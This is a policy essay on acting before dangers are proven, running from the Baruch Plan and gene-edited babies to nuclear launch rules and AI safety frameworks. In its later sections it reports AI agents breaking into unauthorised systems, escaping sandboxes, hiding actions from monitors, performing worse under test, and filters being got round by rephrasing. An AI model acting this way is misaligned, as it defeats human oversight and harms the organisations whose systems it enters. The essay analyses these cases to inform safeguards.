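In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs, of which it then had about a dozen at most. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls afterwards. A UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s there were more than 60,000 warheads in the world.

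People in 1946 knew how destructive the atomic bomb was. The United States and the Soviet Union also knew how useful it was, and each would have had to trust the other during the years it took to carry out an agreement. Stalin might have refused even a fairer offer than the Baruch Plan, since he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb the year before.

The other failure involved a danger that nearly everyone in the field had discussed. In 2015, three years after researchers showed how to edit genes cheaply with a method called CRISPR, an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies before the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed. Many countries already had laws against it. China's guidelines forbade it but carried no penalties. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin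 girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

Several foreign scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan to create gene-edited babies and did not stop him. A Chinese court jailed him for three years for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Passing such a law in 2015 would have had almost no downside.

### What the successes have in common

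The usual explanation for the successes is that the target was narrow, the technology had little military value, few actors had to cooperate, and substitutes were available. The table compares the six cases on these conditions.

| Case | Narrow target | Low military value | Few actors | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Doubtful | Many laboratories, few funders | Safer bacteria |
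| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes | Few producers | Dazzlers, ordinary weapons |
| Asteroid survey | Yes | Yes | One agency was enough | None needed |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Unclear | Few laboratories | Mirror molecules made without cells |
| Baruch Plan | No | No | Two that mattered most | None |
| Gene-edited babies | Yes | Yes | Many clinics and laboratories | Sperm washing |

The failures in the table are more informative than the successes because they show that safeguards can fail even when few actors are involved or the technology has no military value. The Baruch Plan needed only two governments to agree, but the bomb was too valuable to both. Gene-edited babies had no military value, and He Jiankui's patients had an alternative, since clinics can wash the sperm of a man with HIV to avoid infecting his partner or child. But a single scientist with modest equipment could defeat the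 policy, and no penalty deterred him.

The asteroid survey didn't require anyone to give anything up, so it provides little evidence about whether people can agree on restraint.

The convention that produced the laser ban offers a better comparison. In November 2026 its members met in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human oversight. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding ones. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. According to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the members agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding.

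Talks on autonomous weapons took place under the same treaty and voting rule as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, but autonomous weapons were much more useful. Activists say drones able to strike on their own have already seen limited use in war, whereas no army had come to depend on blinding lasers by 1995. Relations between the great powers were also far better in 1995, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of military usefulness.

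A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons looks more like a ban on blinding lasers than a ban on autonomous drones. It would cover a narrow use, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Those with submarines and airborne command posts have other ways to make sure they can retaliate. Machine launch has little military value, except perhaps for a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike.

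### Why prevention is hard to prove

Even the measures counted as successes may not have prevented anything. If a harm never occurs, its absence doesn't show whether the measure stopped it or it would not have happened anyway.

Suppose that people think a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and that a real danger would certainly strike within 20 years if nobody acted. They adopt a safeguard that works 90% of the time, and 20 years pass quietly. The probability that the danger was real is now

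0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.99

or about 9.1%. Two decades without a disaster have taught them almost nothing, because the safeguard would have hidden most of the evidence. Without the safeguard, the same quiet years would have shown that the danger was not real.

When a year passes without a catastrophe, supporters of the safeguard can claim that it worked, and opponents can claim that it wasted money. Officials also have little incentive to adopt precautions, because voters can see what a precaution costs but nobody can identify the people it saved.

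Researchers can sometimes find other evidence by studying the danger directly, as they did with the mouse virus, or by looking at what people gave up. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in the month of the ban, which suggests that the campaign changed a decision, although the army might have lost interest in the weapon anyway.

Another method is to compare places that took the precaution with places that did not. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January. Italy and Russia had prepared much less and also had few failures. Some of the software they used had been repaired by foreign companies, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that some of the money was wasted. No such comparison is possible for nuclear war or a worldwide epidemic, because everyone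 shares the outcome.

It is fairer to judge a precaution by what people knew when they took it than by what happened afterwards. In 1974 biologists knew of a plausible way their experiments could cause harm but had no data on the risk, and pausing delayed their work by seven months. The pause was sensible even if the danger was imaginary. By the same standard, a state that gave a machine launch authority would have made an unwise decision, even if it was lucky enough to have no accident for 20 years.

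### American rules on machine launch

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This wording is unusually broad, because "informing" covers warnings and advice. But it was a statement of policy, which a later administration can replace. In February 2023 the United States included a similar clause in a draft political declaration on military AI, but dropped it from the version that other states endorsed in November.

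In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed a bill to bar the use of federal money for an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. The bill never became law, but cutting off money is a practical way to enforce such a rule because a launch system takes years of funding to build.

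Congress adopted a weaker measure in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. The section declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions how the weapons work, how messages from commanders are checked, and the human actions needed to carry out a president's decision. It sets no penalty and no spending limit. It also protects the steps after a decision better than the decision itself, since a president who acts on a faulty AI-written warning still satisfies the requirement for human action.

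The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of June 2026 returned to a categorical ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's Republican majority accepted the text from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, so the idea has bipartisan support. The draft does not cover nuclear targeting, although the 2023 bill had covered target selection by weapons without human control. The ban could cover advisory systems if recommending a launch counts as part of the decision, but the draft leaves this unclear. Under the narrower reading, AI could still do everything except give the order.

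The clause's progress has since depended on unrelated disputes. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. In July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on it because of President Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own version that month by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk lists a programme for reporting AI incidents among the House bill's provisions but mentions no ban on machine launch. Negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a final text in late November, so the ban was not yet law.

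### Agreements between the United States and China

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two had said this together. The affirmation doesn't define human control, create any duty under international law, or give either side a way to check on the other. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, not anything that leads up to it.

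Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what they had agreed in an interview with CNBC. AsiaOne reported him as saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

The report does not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch is surely a major military action. The understanding is wider than the one from 2024 because it also covers conventional war, but it is vaguer, since a human who is "involved" may have much less power than one who is in control. The evidence for it is one official's account of a conversation, so later disputes about what the presidents promised will be hard to settle unless the two governments publish a text.

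### The UN resolution

In October 2025 Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command (UN library record, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control*, 2025). The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions.

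The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025) goes further than any of the American or Chinese statements. It "demands" human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system (NC3), including warning and advice. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which their command systems will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. Its reasons include shortened response times, automation bias and false outputs from AI.

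General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so the word "demands" overstates this one's legal force. States are to report on their safeguards voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government can withhold whatever it likes. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico stressed when introducing the draft that it would cost nothing and create no new mechanism. These assurances probably won votes, but without a new mechanism nobody checks whether states comply.

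The nine countries that voted against the resolution were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of them have nuclear weapons. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it, but Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

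Russia gave the fullest reasons. Its delegate told the committee that the subject belonged in wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among the states that have the weapons. He also called the draft premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, and any commitment would be open to many interpretations.

The point about definitions is reasonable for NC3 as a whole, because warning systems have used computers for decades and it isn't obvious which of them count as AI or how much oversight is enough. It is much weaker for launch, because a rule that no launch order may take effect until an authorised person has given it would not need to define AI. States could adopt that rule while they went on arguing about the rest.

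The American position is less clear. The United States also voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, objecting that it could lead towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". Klare considers the vote on the nuclear text consistent with that outlook. Britain and France did not oppose the companion resolution, so they evidently objected to something in the nuclear one, even though it notes their own policy of human control with apparent approval. They may have disliked its opening statement that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons guarantees against their use, or the idea that other states could demand an account of their command systems. Either guess would explain why states voted against a principle they say they follow.

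Some states objected more mildly. Japan abstained because it thought the text should weigh the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but complained that one paragraph confused ordinary digital faults with faults specific to AI. Egypt regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their original ambition in an attempt to win over the nuclear powers, who "still elected to turn their back".

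The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. This guarantees only that states can discuss it, and a second resolution would meet the same objections unless its sponsors narrowed its scope. At separate UN talks on military AI in Geneva in 2026, many participants insisted that humans must make nuclear decisions, but states were still far apart on the remedy. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that the measures under discussion ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge.

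### What the rules leave out

The table compares the six main instruments.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Launch decision | Warning and advice | Targeting | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bill, 2023 | Nobody, never enacted | Yes | No | Yes, without human control | None |
| Section 1638, 2024 | US policy, no penalty | Partly | No | No | None |
| Biden–Xi, 2024 | Political promise by two states | Yes | No | No | None |
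| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Recommendation to all states | Yes | Yes | Not named | Voluntary reports |
| Senate draft, 2026 | US government, if enacted | Yes | Unclear | No | None between states |
| Trump–Xi, 2026 | Understanding, no published text | By implication | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

Nearly all of them cover the launch decision, but only the resolution clearly covers warning and advice, where armed forces are already introducing AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, called AI and machine learning "now integral" to how the command interprets large amounts of data.

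Targeting has received little more attention. A ban on machine launch would still allow a program to pick and revise targets, because the program itself launches nothing. In peacetime, officers have months to check targets picked in advance. In a crisis, though, the program might revise them too late for anyone to check.

Verification is the hardest gap to close. Inspectors can count warheads, but whether a launch needs human approval may depend on a few lines of code or the position of a switch, and a state could change either after the inspectors left. No state would willingly show a rival how its launch orders work, since the rival might learn how to block or forge them. New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026, so the two countries have no current inspections to build on.

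States could still offer each other partial evidence by publishing the rule that a named office-holder must approve every launch, describing in general terms how they test it, and having retired officers from both sides compare procedures. These measures would not catch a state determined to cheat, but they would make an accidental drift towards automation easier to notice. They would be easiest to agree on before automated systems are in place.

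### Whether a cheap promise is worth having

These promises are easy to make, which is a reason to doubt them. A state that wants to automate launch can promise not to and then cheat.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival secretly intends to automate its launches. If it has this intention, it will still promise not to automate them 80% of the time, to avoid suspicion. If it doesn't, it will make the promise 90% of the time and otherwise refuse for unrelated reasons, such as a general dislike of UN resolutions. The chance that it intends to automate then falls to about 4.5% after a promise and rises to about 9.5% after a refusal. On these numbers, neither the statements of 2024 and 2026 nor the votes against the resolution should change anyone's estimate much.

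But a promise can also change what its maker does later. A government that bans machine launch when it has no use for the capability also binds its successors, one of whom may be frightened enough to want it. A funding ban is especially useful because a launch system takes years to build and test. Most of those years will pass without a crisis, so engineers and budget officers will have time to object that the project is illegal. A president could try to repeal the law, but would have to do it in public. A secret programme might evade the ban, but many people would have to keep quiet about it.

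A declaration can be worth negotiating even if it reduces the danger only slightly. In the invented example at the start, the expected loss from a machine launch is $100 million, so lowering the danger by 1% is worth $1 million, which is probably more than the declaration costs to negotiate.

A promise that costs little does harm if it replaces a better measure. If legislators pass a launch ban, decide that it is enough, and drop a plan for independent checks on warnings that would have cut the danger by a tenth, they lose $10 million of protection to gain $1 million. The current instruments carry this risk because they address the dramatic danger and mostly ignore the likelier one, in which a person approves a launch by relying on a machine's output. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.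 These could include a minimum time for human review, two independent kinds of sensor behind every warning, and staff who can still read the raw data. Such safeguards cost more than a declaration, so a government's willingness to pay for them would be better evidence of its intentions.

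## How precaution is built into AI safety rules

Rules for frontier AI are harder to write early than a ban on machine launch, because nobody knows exactly what future systems will be able to do or which safeguards will work on them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. The report says that "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but that waiting for firm proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

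The first edition, in January 2025, warned that early measures might turn out to be unnecessary. The 2026 wording adds the worry that a bad rule can become hard to remove, just as Collingridge argued that a bad technology can.

Some of the missing evidence does not exist yet. Researchers can't reliably predict which abilities a model will gain from training, or explain how it arrives at an answer. Companies keep other evidence private, such as internal test results and the safety problems they met during development. Research may eventually fill the scientific gaps, but governments won't get the companies' evidence just by waiting.

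### Whether to demand evidence first

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should first establish the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, asked for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal".

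This view has good arguments behind it. A rule designed for an imagined danger can easily fail to address the real one, and people seldom recheck a rule once they have adopted it. Marginal risk is also the right quantity to consider, because restricting a model protects nobody if the model only repeats what a library book explains equally well.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that demanding evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. The companies that a law would restrict also produce or pay for much of the research, and they choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because a plaintiff could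 use the document in court. A legislator who waits for documented dangers may therefore wait a long time, whether or not the dangers exist.

Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They present quotations from a 1965 hearing on smoking, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter about AI, and ask readers to guess which is which. This comparison is the weakest part of their case, because people would ask for more evidence in much the same words whether they were stalling or the evidence was thin.

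Casper and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing understanding. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had nine of these fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one.

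They call the downside of a process rule such as registration "practically negligible", which understates it. Paperwork burdens small companies more than large ones, and risk assessments that nobody reads can make officials think a danger is under control. But a mistaken reporting duty does far less harm than a mistaken ban, so reporting duties need much less evidence to justify them.

The two camps turned out to hold fairly similar views. After his veto, Newsom appointed an expert group led by Li and two others, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group supported evidence-based policy but counted modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. It pointed out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

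The analogy is sound, but it depends heavily on physics. Scientists in 1945 could predict roughly what a bomb would do because they had a well-tested theory of fission. Only some AI dangers can be predicted on a comparable basis. If a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, doctors can predict the consequences without an outbreak. Nobody has an equally good theory of whether a future system would escape human control.

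California followed the group's advice in September 2025 with SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Most of the law's requirements are procedural, so it left open what to do about costly measures such as withholding a model or stopping its development.

### The steps of an if-then commitment

The AI industry's main answer to that question is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or sign of danger appears. The developer postpones the costly measure until there is evidence for it, but decides beforehand what will count as evidence and what must follow. In terms of the worked example on waiting, the commitment should make people more likely to act on a signal when it comes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which typically contain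 such commitments. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

The company begins by naming a danger, such as a model that helps people without scientific training make a biological weapon. A danger it doesn't name gets no safeguard. Most frameworks cover weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour, and pay less attention to unlawful surveillance or sexual images made without consent. A company can also describe a danger too narrowly. Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks list hacking under misuse, which suggests a human attacker, but in 2026 AI agents from several companies broke into computers that nobody had authorised them to enter.

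The next element is the capability threshold, a defined level of ability at which a model requires stated safeguards. In OpenAI's framework, a model is "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. These definitions leave a lot of room for judgement, for example about whether a much faster version of an old attack counts as a new pathway. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power often set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, but AI companies typically don't. Some thresholds had not been defined. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy defined its AI Safety Levels (ASL) only up to ASL-3 and left ASL-4 and above for later.

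The company then tests each new model against the threshold. Models can find shortcuts in multiple-choice questions, which makes them look more capable than they are. Tests can also understate a model's abilities, which is more dangerous. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, and in experiments some have performed worse than they could. Even if a model isn't hiding an ability, a result below the threshold shows only that these testers did not bring the ability out with the tools and time they had, and users may later do so.

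If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to put the safeguard in place, such as tighter security around the model's weights, filters on what it will answer, or monitoring of what it does. Researchers can still get past many filters by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Monitoring can fail too. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

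Because tests can miss abilities, the company should also leave a margin and set off the alarm well below the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test. Testers might miss up to 10 points of its ability. New models gain 5 points a month, the company tests every three months, and the safeguard takes two months to install. The alarm should then go off at

60 − 10 − (3 × 5) − (2 × 5) = 25

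If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the alarm threshold falls to 60 − 10 − 30 − 20, or 0. Every model would then set off the alarm, so the company might as well install the safeguard immediately. Faster progress can therefore turn an if-then commitment into an unconditional one, unless the company tests more often or prepares the safeguard beforehand.

Finally, the company has to keep its promise. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found uneven compliance with earlier voluntary commitments, and note that no standardised external audit exists for the current ones.

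### Safeguards for dangers that tests cannot rule out

A commitment also needs a rule for unclear test results. The rule could require safeguards only once a test proves that a model is dangerous, or it could require them unless the tests rule the danger out.

Suppose experts see a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. The company's test would reveal the ability 80% of the time if it were there, and never gives a false alarm. The test finds nothing. The chance that the model has the ability is now

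0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8)

or about 4.8%. A company that waits for proof will add no safeguards. A company that adds them unless the chance is below 1% has to act, even though its own test came back clean. To avoid the safeguards, it would need a test that misses fewer than about 4% of dangerous models.

The "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread statement did for any activity that might do harm. The rule is easier to defend than the statement because it names the danger and states the remedy.

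In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. In one small trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and people with only the internet scored 25%. Each figure had a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or above 6. The protections included tighter security around the model's weights and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters covered a narrow range of topics, so they affected most users very little.

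OpenAI did the same two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it gave its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary "High" rating for cyber abilities.

These decisions were sensible, partly because the safeguards imposed little burden. Suppose the danger in the example would do 1,000 units of damage. At a probability of 4.8%, the expected loss is 48 units. Filters that impose a burden of 5 units and stop most of the harm are clearly worth having, but a halt to development that imposes a burden of 200 isn't. A rule that starts safeguards on weak evidence therefore suits measures like the filters much better than measures like the halt, and a company that applied it to both would have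 a strong motive to find that its tests had ruled the danger out.

OpenAI's framework called for a halt to further development of a model at the "Critical" level until safeguards and security met the standard for that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was "Critical" in cyber abilities, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September it rated Astra "Critical", the first model to receive that rating. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, but restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

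So the commitment had an effect before the tests were conclusive. But within a month, OpenAI decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough to go ahead. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no established mechanism for checking such decisions before a release.

### Laws that wait for a condition

Legislatures can make conditional promises too. A 1970 American law gives unemployed people up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when unemployment in their state passes a set level. The extra benefits start automatically, so politicians don't have to agree in the middle of a recession that it has become serious. A contingent law like this can shorten the legal lead time, because most of the arguing is over before the danger arrives.

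The same law shows how a condition can become outdated. It measures unemployment by counting people who claim benefits, but in later decades a smaller share of the unemployed claimed them. In several recessions the measured rate stayed too low to start the payments even in badly hit states, so Congress still had to pass emergency programmes.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. Computing power is easy to measure and to estimate before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Developers now also improve models by giving them more computing power when they answer a question, which the threshold doesn't count. Casper and colleagues still defend such thresholds for process rules, arguing that at worst some companies do unnecessary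 paperwork.

Unlike a company's promise, a law also binds the company's rivals, so a careful company doesn't lose its position to one that promised nothing. The company also can't rewrite a law. However, outsiders have to be able to check whether the condition that triggers a precaution has been met, and at present the companies run most of the tests themselves.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government should be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Its chief executive went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements, including mandatory tests and independent evaluators working inside the companies. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block training and internal use as well as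 commercial release. This broader power matters because a rule that applies only at release would not have covered most of the incidents of 2026.

Under Amodei's plan, an agency would set the capability thresholds, and companies could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without adequate safeguards. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones, whether or not tests find it dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. A fixed delay also applies to models whose dangerous abilities the tests have missed, but 14 days, or even 90, may not be long enough to find those abilities.

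OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

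(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

and a lower figure is better. A model that gives every next piece a probability of 1 in 16 has a perplexity of 16.

A perplexity threshold would not require anyone to name the right danger in advance, since perplexity tracks general ability. But the figure depends on how a developer divides the text. If a model gives each piece of text a probability of 1 in 16, its perplexity is 16. If another model splits each piece in two and gives each half a probability of 1 in 4, it predicts the text equally well (¼ × ¼ = 1/16), but its perplexity is 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate the measure differently. Regulators also can't learn much from perplexity about what a model can do with better tools or further training, which are now important sources of improvement. It might serve as an early warning that leads to closer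 tests, provided that an outside body sets the text and the method.

UA.News notes that OpenAI does not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's plan is clearer on both points, but Anthropic could be accused of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to burden its competitors. An independent agency would reduce this risk if it set the thresholds without relying on the companies for its experts.

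### How the promises held up in 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy contained the strongest promise in the industry, which was to pause development if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if one careful developer stops, less careful ones will set the pace.

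This may well be true, but it was equally true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. An if-then commitment is supposed to hold even when the promised action becomes difficult, and the company changed the terms as that point came closer. To its credit, Anthropic made the change openly. A promise that everyone expects a company to break under pressure gives less protection than it seems to, and could lead governments to think they don't need a law.

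Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their AI had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. All four cases arose from tests. Testing, the third step of the commitment, was meant to detect the danger, but it caused harm because the companies had not properly sealed off the models.

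Discovery was also slow. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. Google's break-ins happened in May, and the company disclosed them in September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to *The Straits Times*.

OpenAI then paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic also paused some of its training. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. During this pause, OpenAI ran an exercise that it could have run before July, in which teams of agents tried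 to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

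Two later decisions came before any known harm from the models concerned. In late September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour that worried its researchers. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of development, for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better security and alignment than it could yet provide.

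| Date | Measure | Prompted by | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | Tests that could not rule out help with weapons | Before harm |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's "High" rating in biology and chemistry | Same | Before harm |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's "High" cyber rating | Possible ability to help with serious attacks | Before harm |
| August 2026 | Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Break-ins and an escape from a sandbox | After harm |
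| September 2026 | OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra | Assessment of its cyber abilities | Before release, after break-ins by OpenAI's agents |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's second training pause | A model's unauthorised internet access | After an escape, before known damage |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Unauthorised behaviour and researchers' concerns | Before release, after earlier incidents |
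| November 2026 | Anthropic's pretraining delay | A higher standard set by the company | Before harm from the new model |

The measures that companies clearly took before anything went wrong required little sacrifice, such as filters and security controls. Until September, the companies gave up training time only after something had gone wrong. The later decisions are harder to classify. As far as is known, GPT-6.1 Astra had not harmed anyone outside OpenAI, but it is doubtful that OpenAI would have shelved it without the experience of the summer. The same goes for Anthropic's delay, even if no single incident caused it. A government that wants precautions requiring large sacrifices before the first accident has little reason to be reassured by this record. However, the accidents were small compared with the catastrophes the frameworks describe, and companies did learn from them.

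*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week November delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At the doubling times given earlier, AI time horizons grow by about 15 to 27% in six weeks. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur. But it continued its smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, because other news may have moved the price that day, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

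The delay is also awkward for the February argument. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead, so its revised policy would seldom require it to pause. Since it held back anyway, it is evidently willing to do more than it has promised, but its competitors cannot know when it will do so again. OpenAI similarly complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

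Amodei says the delay will last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. He also writes that the company believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is worded as an if-then commitment, but it has no published threshold or test, and only Anthropic can say whether the condition holds.

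## Whether to slow frontier AI before the worst scenarios are shown to be possible

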